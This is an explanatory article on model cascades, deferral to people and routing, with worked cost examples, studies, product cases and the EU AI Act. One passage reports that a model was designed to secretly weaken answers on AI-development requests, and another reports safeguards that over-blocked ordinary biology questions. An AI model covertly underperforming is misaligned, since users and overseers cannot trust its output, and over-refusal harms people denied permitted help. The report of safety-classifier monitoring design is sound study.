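Training the model and the deferral rule together can be computationally harder than training a model alone. In ordinary training, a computer can find an error-free linear rule quickly if one exists. Now suppose that one linear rule can decide who answers, another can give the model's answers, and together with the person they make no errors. Mozannar and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair of rules with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of problem that most complexity theorists believe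 are different, are the same. They also give an exact method that works for datasets of moderate size and lets the designer cap the share of queries sent to the person. The proof concerns the worst case, and real data may be easier. Still, a poor result from joint training doesn't show that the person and the model have no complementary strengths.

A statistical guarantee that limits the small model's selective risk holds for the answers the model keeps, whether the other queries go to a larger model, to a person or to nobody. It doesn't cover the answers that the larger model or the person gives.

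The area under the risk-coverage curve is the wrong measure for a cascade or for human deferral, because it leaves out the model or person that answers the deferred queries. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a better way to compare such systems, using total loss. If a system has an error rate E and defers a share D of its queries, with a penalty c for each deferral, its total loss is E + c × D. Plotting this loss against c gives a straight line for each system, and the lowest line at any value of c belongs to the best system for that penalty.

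### A worked example

The same method works with the price of an error in place of the price of deferral. In this invented example, a system receives 1,000 queries in three groups:

| | Queries | Small model right | Large model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle | 200 | 65% | 88% | 95% |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per query | | $0.001 | $0.02 | $4 |

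Except when the large model works alone, the small model answers every query first, and its confidence score identifies the group without mistakes. The operator can then choose among these systems:

| System | Errors | Unanswered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 161 | 0 | $1 |
| Small model, abstaining on the middle and hard groups | 21 | 300 | $1 |
| Cascade: large model takes the middle and hard groups | 95 | 0 | $7 |
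| Large model alone | 88 | 0 | $20 |
| Large model takes the middle group, people the hard group | 55 | 0 | $405 |
| People take the middle and hard groups | 41 | 0 | $1,201 |

Compared with the two-model cascade, sending the hard group to people avoids 40 errors for an extra $398, or about $10 per error. Sending them the middle group as well avoids only 14 more errors for another $796, or about $57 per error. The fee per query is the same for both groups, but people are 40 percentage points more accurate than the large model on hard queries and only 7 points on middle ones.

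Both systems that include people still use the small model's answers on the easy group, where it makes 21 errors and the large model would make 14. Replacing its answers with the large model's costs $14 and avoids 7 errors, or $2 per error. An operator willing to pay $10 to avoid an error on a hard query should also pay $2 to avoid one on an easy query, so stakes that justify using a person also justify this replacement.

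If the operator can choose a different answerer for each group, the best arrangement depends on the price of an error:

| Price of an error | Best arrangement | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 cents | Small model for everything | 161 | $1 |
| 10 cents to $2 | Small model for easy queries, large model for the rest | 95 | $7 |
| $2 to $10 | Large model for everything | 88 | $20 |
| $10 to $57 | Large model for easy and middle queries, people for hard ones | 48 | $419 |
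| Over $57 | Large model for easy queries, people for the rest | 34 | $1,215 |

Whatever an error costs, combining the small model's answers with human review is never the best choice. In the last two rows the small model still runs, at a cost of $1, but only to sort the queries. The system could use the large model's confidence score for that instead.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* suggests a simple case in which someone has to redo the task after a mistake. If that takes five minutes at a wage of $24 an hour, the error costs $2, which is not a high price for an error.

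Real scores missort some queries, which strengthens the case for using the large model. Suppose another 20 hard queries look easy. The small model would get 14 of them wrong and the large model 10. Using the large model on all 720 queries that look easy would then avoid 11 errors for $14.40, or $1.31 per error.

### Studies on the same data

Few studies compare these approaches on the same queries, and those that pair language models with people generally assume that the person is always right. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested cheap automatic labels used alone, selectively and as the first stage of a cascade, on 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 items. The cheap labels came from Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch also used, and the larger models were 19 language models.

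Jev did moderately well at selective prediction. On the median task, 37.6% of its labels had a confidence of at least 0.9, and 81.5% of those were right. Before the study, Ibrahim and Zaki had registered a target of 85% accuracy at 15% coverage. Jev far exceeded the coverage target but missed the accuracy target. Cascades did better. Passing low-confidence items to a language model was at least as accurate as using that model for every item, at a quarter to half of the cost.

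Three tasks show why the choice of alternative matters. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which gives every label equal weight:

| Task | Jev | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes in a word's meaning | 68.3 | 84.9 |
| Identifying features of Indian English | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Rating empathy in support conversations | 26.9 | 31.4 |

On the first task, a larger model could improve the labels a lot. On the second, Jev scored higher than all 19 language models, although the difference could be chance, and deferral would risk replacing good labels with worse ones. On the third, every model scored below the 33.3 expected from random guessing. Jev's confidence did not help there either, because its most confident labels were right 38.3% of the time, about as often as always choosing the most common label. A small classifier trained for that task in an earlier study scored 71.6.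 The useful alternative for the doubtful empathy items was therefore a specialised model, but an operator who compared only sizes and prices would have sent them to a larger one.

A second comparison is between single models and cascades, all of which can pass queries to a person. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, the early version of their cascade paper, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) gave each single model its own abstention threshold and set the same hand-over penalty for every system, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

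However, the paper gives two versions of the loss. The definition sets the penalty for a hand-over at 0.1 errors. The formula for tuning the thresholds starts from 1 and subtracts only the right answers that the models return, so a hand-over adds 1.1 in total, which is worse than returning a wrong answer. This formula may be a misprint, but if the experiments used it, the thresholds would have been set to hand almost nothing to a person, and the cascade's lower loss on three of the four datasets would be weak evidence about human deferral.

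### What makes a comparison unfair

**Different coverage.** A fair comparison of two systems either holds coverage equal or assigns a penalty to each unanswered query. In the invented example, the abstaining small model gets 21 of its 700 answers wrong (3.0%), while the system that sends both harder groups to people gets 41 of 1,000 wrong (4.1%). The second system has the higher error rate even though it gives the same answers to the 700 easy queries and correctly answers 280 queries that the first leaves unanswered. The 5% fall in errors from early abstention is a real example of this problem, since it came only from answering fewer queries.

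**Uncounted human costs.** If the operator leaves out the $4 fee, the system with people on both harder groups seems to cost $1, compared with $20 for the large model, while making fewer than half as many errors. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, instead treats human review as part of the system under test, with its own reliability and cost.

Training a deferral rule also takes people's time. DeSalvo and colleagues note that most studies assume designers know the experts' costs or can easily obtain them. At $4 each, 5,000 expert answers for training cost $20,000, as much as 5,000 hand-overs. If a test ends before the reviewers have finished, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* adds the expected cost of clearing the remaining queue to each system's total, so that leaving a backlog doesn't make a system look cheaper.

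**Perfect simulated experts.** Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, give a formula for the highest fee at which human review saves money:

break-even fee = reduction in the total cost of errors ÷ number of queries reviewed

Suppose each error in the invented example costs $40. People get 10 of the 200 middle queries wrong and the large model gets 24 wrong, so sending these queries to people avoids 14 errors, and the break-even fee is 14 × $40 ÷ 200 = $2.80 per query. At $4 per query, review is not worthwhile. It would look worthwhile if people were assumed to make no mistakes, because review would then avoid all 24 errors and the break-even fee would be $4.80. Singh and colleagues also account for reviewers' mistakes by adding the expected cost of those mistakes to the fee.

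Experiments commonly use perfect experts because real experts' predictions are hard to get. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for learning to defer, describes collecting such predictions for large datasets as currently infeasible and recommends more realistic simulations. Even with real experts, the correct answers have to come from someone else, because an expert graded against their own answers would score 100%. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that a consensus of three or more radiologists can supply the correct answer, while a radiologist outside that group acts as the expert.

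Rao and Callison-Burch measured cascades that started with Jev against the larger model alone, using the best thresholds found after seeing the results. On one set of medical answers, a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 Luna was 9.6 points more accurate than Luna. But Jev alone was already 6.9 points more accurate than Luna, so the cascade added only 2.7. On the chemistry answers, the best threshold for the same pair deferred nothing, so the 2.3-point gain over Luna came from Jev alone. A cascade should have to beat the best single model at the same cost, with a threshold chosen on separate queries.

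When some errors do far more harm than others, a comparison should weight each error by its harm instead of counting all errors equally. In one of the datasets Singh and colleagues used, 0.17% of card transactions are fraudulent. A model that approves every transaction is right 99.83% of the time but misses every fraud.

### Which approach suits which conditions

A two-model cascade suits work in which errors cost little, the large model is much more expensive than the small one, and the large model is clearly better on the queries where the small one has low confidence. In the invented example, this range of error costs runs from ten cents to two dollars. When errors cost more than a few dollars, the large model should normally answer the routine queries too, unless the small model is equally accurate on them or its speed is valuable.

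Deferring a query to a person is worthwhile when the person's accuracy exceeds the best model's by more than the fee divided by the cost of an error. With a fee of $4 and errors that cost $20, the gap must be more than 20 percentage points. It is 40 points for the hard group, so deferral is worthwhile there, but only 7 for the middle group. If reviewers are scarce rather than expensive, the same rule applies with a higher price per deferral. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a cap on the deferral rate is generally equivalent to such a price. A team that can review only 100 queries should choose hard ones, because that avoids 40 errors, compared with 7 for middle queries.

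Selective prediction is the best choice when leaving a query unanswered costs less than any available answer. If an error costs $20, a person's answer to a hard query has an expected cost of $6, which is the $4 fee plus $2 for a 10% chance of error. The large model's answer has an expected cost of $10.02, so the system should decline a hard query if leaving it unanswered costs less than $6. For a middle query, the threshold is $2.42, the expected cost of the large model's answer. A search tool whose users can easily look elsewhere might meet this condition, but a service that must eventually decide every case would not. Abstention is also right when no available model or person can answer reliably, as with the language models on the empathy task.

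If the alternative's accuracy varies by subject, the system needs a separate threshold for each subject or a learned rule. An operator can check whether it varies by sending 100 queries from each of the three groups to both alternatives. This would cost $6 for the large model and $1,200 for people, and would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 6 percentage points in each group.

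## Use in products and regulated work

Companies choose between models automatically to save money, improve answers and limit harm. The best-known example, ChatGPT's automatic switching between a fast model and a reasoning model, launched in August 2025 and has since mostly disappeared, but automatic switching for safety has lasted longer.

### ChatGPT's automatic choice of model

When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each message. According to OpenAI, the choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The system was a router rather than a cascade because it chose before either model had answered. OpenAI kept training it on measured correctness, which responses people preferred and when they switched models themselves. A switch to the reasoning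 model suggests that the fast model's answer was poor, but users who don't notice a mistake have no reason to switch.

The Decoder reported that month that some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI brought back a manual choice of modes. But the router probably raised OpenAI's costs compared with the old menu, because it made expensive answers more common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures don't show whether the router sent the right questions to those models.

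In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for Go, its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes the money OpenAI would save. All three explanations could be true.

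The waiting time alone could outweigh the benefit of a more accurate answer. If a user's time is worth $10 an hour, a three-minute wait costs 50 cents. If a wrong answer costs that user $2, the reasoning model has to be at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right for the wait to be worthwhile. On many everyday questions, the gain in accuracy won't be that large.

Plus and Pro users kept ChatGPT's router until OpenAI retired it on September 14, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI has also removed it from most workspaces for large organisations and universities, though OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* lists an exception for those with specialised medical routing. In the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains how to change this.

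Most paying users now set the amount of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with four levels, from Instant to Extra High, that all use the same model, GPT-6 Sol. A fifth level, Pro, uses a stronger model. ChatGPT still changes models when some users reach a usage limit. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking after the weekly limit. This switch controls cost and doesn't depend on how hard the next question is.

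### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI also used the router to limit harm. In September 2025, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. Many users of the older GPT-4o objected when tests began. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that users could ask which model was active.

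A few days later, OpenAI began sending these messages to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead of the reasoning model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 3 report that an update had made the fast model as good as the reasoning model in such conversations. The change follows from the rule for deferral, because once two models are equally likely to respond well, the slower one adds only cost and delay. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, a figure that measures the improvement in the default model rather than the benefit of routing.

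After the December rollback, ChatGPT also stopped switching free users to a different model when their messages showed distress. OpenAI justified this by pointing to better safety scores for the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety on the Plus and Pro plans.

### Layered safety classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade to decide whether an exchange with Claude gives dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.

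The system combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted at 0.45, whereas in most cascades the second answer replaces the first. Combining them works because the probe's and classifier's errors are less alike than those of two separate language models trained for the same job. In tests on recorded attacks, the combination did better than either part alone.

The average compute per exchange in a two-stage cascade is c₁ + D × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute each stage uses per exchange and D is the fraction of exchanges passed to the second stage. This formula explains most of the saving from replacing a small language model with a probe as the first stage. The small model used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of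 it from the first stage, so a more efficient second stage would have saved little. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the whole system's compute at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first generation of classifiers added 23.7%.

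The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where it judged the exchanges without affecting them. For every 100,000 queries, the probe would have flagged about 5,500 for the second check, and the system would have refused about 50, or 0.05%. Some of those 50 may have been dangerous, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries.

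Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The paper's own comparison gives a drop of about 32%, because its version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of real queries. The probe greatly reduced the compute the cascade needed, but the final system refused slightly more queries than the two-stage system without the probe, which refused 0.036%.

OpenAI has a similar cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A filter that uses little compute first picks out conversations on dangerous topics, and only those go to a classifier that uses more.

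### Passing a flagged request to a weaker model

Anthropic's strongest public models don't simply refuse most flagged requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5.2, along with any files, search results and stored memories that the model reads. When a classifier finds a problem, the usual outcome is a "fallback", in which a less capable model answers instead:

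| Flagged subject | What happens |
|---|---|
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 answers |
| Techniques for cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers |

This reverses the usual direction of deferral, because the system moves a request away from the stronger model when that model might answer it too well. If the classifier acts before Fable has written anything, the system works as a router. If the classifier acts partway through an answer, the system resembles a cascade with an early handover, except that it hands over because of the answer's danger rather than its quality.

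The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops without an answer, which amounts to abstention.

Chow's rule helps explain why such a system produces many false alarms. Suppose giving dangerous help is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback. The system should then fall back whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 10,000, so nearly all the requests it diverts could be harmless. An unnecessary refusal is worse for the user than an unnecessary fallback, because after a fallback Opus can still give a useful answer. If a refusal were five times as bad, the threshold for refusing would be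 1 in 2,000, so offering a fallback justifies a more sensitive classifier.

At launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. The safeguards initially blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. According to the safety documentation for the next version, Fable 5.1, its safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

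Users objected most strongly to a safeguard they couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release over a paragraph in its 319-page safety document, which said the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic now lists these requests among those that lead to a visible fallback. Hiding the change is a practical problem as well as an ethical one, because users who don't know an answer is weaker have no reason to check it or look elsewhere.

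### Amazon's product catalogue

The most detailed recent evidence on a commercial task comes from *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026). The Amazon researchers tested a cascade that fills in product details, such as material or voltage, from the text of a listing. Sometimes the right output is "no value", because the detail doesn't apply or the text doesn't give it. Unlike abstention in selective prediction, "no value" is an answer that can be right or wrong.

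The small model was Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained on about nine million examples. The large one was Qwen3-235B-A22B, without special training. The cascade kept every "no value" answer from the small model and passed on its least confident values, using the average log-probability of the tokens as the score. People had labelled the roughly 408,000 test examples. The published precision and recall figures imply these results per 1,000 fields:

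| | Small model | Cascade | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right value | 743 | 710 | 558 |
| Wrong value | 196 | 162 | 181 |
| "No value", rightly | 54 | 83 | 101 |
| "No value", wrongly | 7 | 45 | 160 |
| Total right | 797 | 793 | 659 |
| Relative cost | 1 | 4.6 | 19.8 |

The cascade raised precision, the share of filled-in values that were right, from 79.1% to 81.5%. However, it cost more than four times as much as the small model, gave slightly fewer right answers overall, and left more fields empty by mistake. Ignoring computing costs, the cascade is worthwhile only if a wrong value does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a wrongly empty field. That may well be true in a shop, where a wrong voltage can lead a customer to buy the wrong product.

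Leaving the small model's least confident values blank would also raise precision, without paying for a second model. Mansoori and colleagues examined this option separately but left it out of their main comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit requires the large model. The reported cost is a little too low. It matches the formula for a router, but a cascade runs the small model on every query, which brings the cost to 4.8.

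Keeping the small model's "no value" answers was sensible because 88% of them were correct, compared with only 39% of the large model's. The confidence score was also slightly worse at separating right from wrong for these answers, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for answers that gave a value.

The score's usefulness varied more between kinds of detail. Its AUROC was 0.86 for numbers but 0.72 for free text. A single threshold could defer 48% of text values and only 15% of yes-or-no values. With a separate threshold for each kind, the cascade deferred 19.3% of queries instead of 26.4%, at almost the same precision. These results come from an offline test, and the paper doesn't say that Amazon uses the cascade in its shop.

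### Asking a person

Some products pass decisions to people. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it sends conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and the company may contact the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. They are the last stage of a cascade, although they judge the user's conduct rather than the model's answer.

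Agents more often defer to the user. ChatGPT's browsing agent asks for confirmation before a consequential action such as a payment or a reservation. By default, ChatGPT also asks the user to approve the text and recipients before it sends a message through Apple's Messages app. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that looks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions. This monitoring can pause the work until the user decides how to proceed.

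The monitoring is triggered by doubt, as a confidence threshold is, but the other requests depend on what is at stake. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time and each request costs the user 10 cents' worth of attention. For a $500 booking, the expected loss from acting alone is 2% of $500, or $10, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would cost only $1 to undo, the expected loss is 2 cents and the agent should go ahead, although a rule based on confidence alone would treat both actions the same way.

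This calculation assumes that the user catches every mistake. If the user catches only one in five, asking about the booking saves an expected $2 instead of $10. Frequent requests could also make people less careful, so asking about trivial actions may lead them to miss mistakes in important ones.

Many users let AI products proceed without asking permission each time. OpenAI reports that more than 70% of those who connect their health data to ChatGPT let it use the data this way. In September 2026, OpenAI made a similar setting the default for new connections, with ChatGPT asking only before sensitive actions such as emailing the data to someone. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users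 also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

Neither figure measures how often people click "approve" without reading. A high approval rate wouldn't be evidence of this, since most requests may deserve approval. A company could measure it by inserting harmless test requests that a careful user would reject, much as an operator audits reviewers with cases whose answers are known.

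### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, judging creditworthiness and assessing students. It would probably apply to a cascade that a European school used to mark students' explanations.

Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

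- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

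These duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether a system can meet Article 14 by sending only its uncertain cases to a person. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and marking, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

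The text gives some support to such a design because it requires that people be able to intervene but doesn't require them to approve every output. The Act's introduction mentions helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", which suggests that intervention can be selective. Article 14 also contains a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for all high-risk decisions if they had wanted a person to check each one.

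Deferral alone would probably still fall short. Staff who see only the uncertain cases can't override the system's confident mistakes, and they can't easily notice when it starts making more of them. Suppose a lender's system decides 9,000 of 10,000 applications itself and passes 1,000 to staff. If 2% of its own decisions are wrong, 180 applicants receive a wrong decision that no employee has looked at. A random check of 450 of the 9,000 would find about nine of these errors, which is enough to notice a large rise in the error rate but leaves about 171 wrong decisions in place. The lender would also need a way for applicants to challenge a decision, staff with the authority to reverse it, and a way to stop the system. Separately, EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and this could apply to the 9,000 decisions even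 if the oversight satisfied Article 14.

Sending every case to a person wouldn't guarantee effective oversight, because reviewers who see the model's answer often accept its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the AI Act requires developers to enable awareness of this bias but doesn't regulate the bias directly. They argue that the Act's focus on developers neglects causes in the system's design and the conditions of its use. On that reading, a lender whose staff hurriedly approve 10,000 recommendations could have weaker oversight than one whose staff carefully examine 1,000 doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.
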